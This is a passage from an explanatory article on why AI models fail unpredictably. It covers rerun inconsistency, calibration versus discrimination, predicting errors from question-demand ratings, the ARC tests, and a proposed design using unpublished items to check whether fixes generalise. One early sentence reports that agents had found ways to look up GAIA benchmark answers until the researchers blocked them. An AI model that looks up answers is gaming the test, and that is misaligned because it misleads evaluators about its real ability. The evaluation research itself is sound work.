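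The study was also limited to one agent program for each benchmark and included none of the GPT-6 models. An early version exaggerated inconsistency because an error in the formula gave a score of 0 to any task with both successes and failures. The team fixed the formula and blocked several ways agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers.

*Beyond accuracy*, a July 2026 paper on medical education, found a more basic kind of unreliability. Twelve models attempted an assessment task three times each. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed it, but several that did excellently on one run failed outright on another. Unlike a systematic error, this kind of failure can show up when someone reruns the task.

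### Are errors becoming easier to predict?

A model with strange failures would be easier to use if its stated confidence were lower on the tasks it was likely to fail. Good calibration, meaning a close match between an agent's stated confidence and its average success, doesn't guarantee this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20% that went wrong.

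Finding these failures requires discrimination, the ability to be more confident about successes than about failures. Rabanser and colleagues measured it by comparing every success with every failure and counting how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Random confidence would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. Users can therefore estimate how often an agent will fail better than before, but they can't always better predict which tasks it will fail.

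The alternative is to predict errors from outside the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed by several of the researchers who wrote the 2024 study of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the work later appeared in *Nature*.

A language model rates what each question demands on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 to 5. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as social science, and features such as how unusual the question is. Another rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. Suppose a model being tested has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there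 is only 2.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and collected answers from 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would get it right. On the same measure as before, where 0.5 is chance, the predictions scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. The researchers attribute it mainly to having too few very hard questions and too narrow a range of examples.

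A benchmark average can't predict which questions a model will get right, since it assigns every question the same chance of success. But the rating method is best suited to failures that come from difficulty rather than from brittle competence. Two versions of the Alice puzzle would probably get the same 19 ratings, so the program could not have predicted GPT-4's very different results on them. The scale for unusual questions might catch some of these failures, but the study doesn't measure how many.

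### A basic weakness or a series of gaps?

In an essay on jagged intelligence in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that models' puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. She attributes the failures to how models learn. People seek out information and test their ideas by acting in the world, while a language model learns mainly by predicting text. She argues that any picture of the world it acquires is therefore unlike ours.

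In one of her examples, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming benchmark problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the training data included the earlier problems. This is good evidence about GPT-4, but it can't show that current models have the same weakness.

The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is fundamental. He had argued in 2023 that predicting words well requires learning a model of the world, so he doesn't think models merely repeat text. His later claim compares models with people, so a high score doesn't refute it if the model needed far more examples than a person would to do as well.

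The other view is that strange failures are gaps that each new generation of models fills. Metz's observation that many of the weaknesses of 2024 have disappeared supports this view, as do the results on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra offers more direct evidence, because it measures how much experience the model needed with each new game. About 500 members of the public had played the same games. With its developer's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player among them on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average.

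ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. It describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The comparison also does not account for what each player learned beforehand. Some of the games are public, so developers can train models on the format, while the people in the study needed no experience with such puzzles.

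The history of the three ARC tests fits both views. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 started near zero on ARC-AGI-3, as we would expect if they had learned one kind of puzzle without a more general skill. The leading models then mastered ARC-AGI-3's games within months, which fits the view that each generation fills gaps. But a low first score is weak evidence of a basic flaw, because ARC Prize designs each test to measure what current models can't yet do. Tests that weren't chosen because models find them hard would give better evidence. If new generations start higher on each unfamiliar test of this kind, they are generalising better.

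Some of the disagreement is also about what words mean. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where experts had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in an AI system. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the field still lacks a science of measurement for predicting how these systems behave.

### How to recognise a general repair

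If a model starts to answer a famous trick question correctly, its developer may have trained it on that question, on many similar ones, or on something that removed the underlying weakness. Evaluators can separate these with items that nobody has published:

| Items | Trained on the famous question | Trained on many similar questions | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous question | Success | Success | Success |
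| Unpublished versions of it | Failure | Success | Success |
| Unpublished items with the same hidden difficulty but a different story | Failure | Failure | Success |

For the car-wash failure, an unpublished version might change the distance and replace the car wash with a garage. An item with a different story might ask whether to phone a watchmaker or walk to the shop to have a new watch battery fitted. The watch has to be at the shop, just as the car has to be at the car wash, but the question involves no car and no choice about driving. Each item also needs a minimal-pair partner, a nearly identical question in which the object can stay at home.

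Evaluators should also give the models equally difficult items that don't test the suspected weakness, because a newer model may be better at everything. Suppose an old model gets 40% of the watch-type items right and 70% of the comparison items. If a new model scores 65% and 95%, it has improved on both, but the weakness remains because the gap is still 30 points. If it scores 94% and 95%, the weakness has gone.

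This test is hardest to run on commercial models, because evaluators have to send the items to the company's servers, and those items may no longer be secret when the next model is tested. Evaluators can write extra items and save them for later models, provided they assign items to each set at random so that one set isn't harder than another.

The evidence suggests that some fixes generalise more than others. Recent models could answer the original "strawberry" question but failed on small variants of it, which suggests they were trained on that famous example. By contrast, the CORE-100 results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can do more than repeat a memorised answer about car washes, though both still acted on some requirements that no longer applied.

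Testing whether known failures have been fixed can't show how many undiscovered ones a model has. Neither can counting the examples that people post online, because that count depends on how many people use the model and how hard they try to make it fail. It would be fairer to search each new model with the same method and budget, confirm the failure patterns on fresh items, and have people answer those items too. If the number of confirmed patterns that people don't share fell from one generation to the next, that would be evidence that strange failures were disappearing and not just changing.
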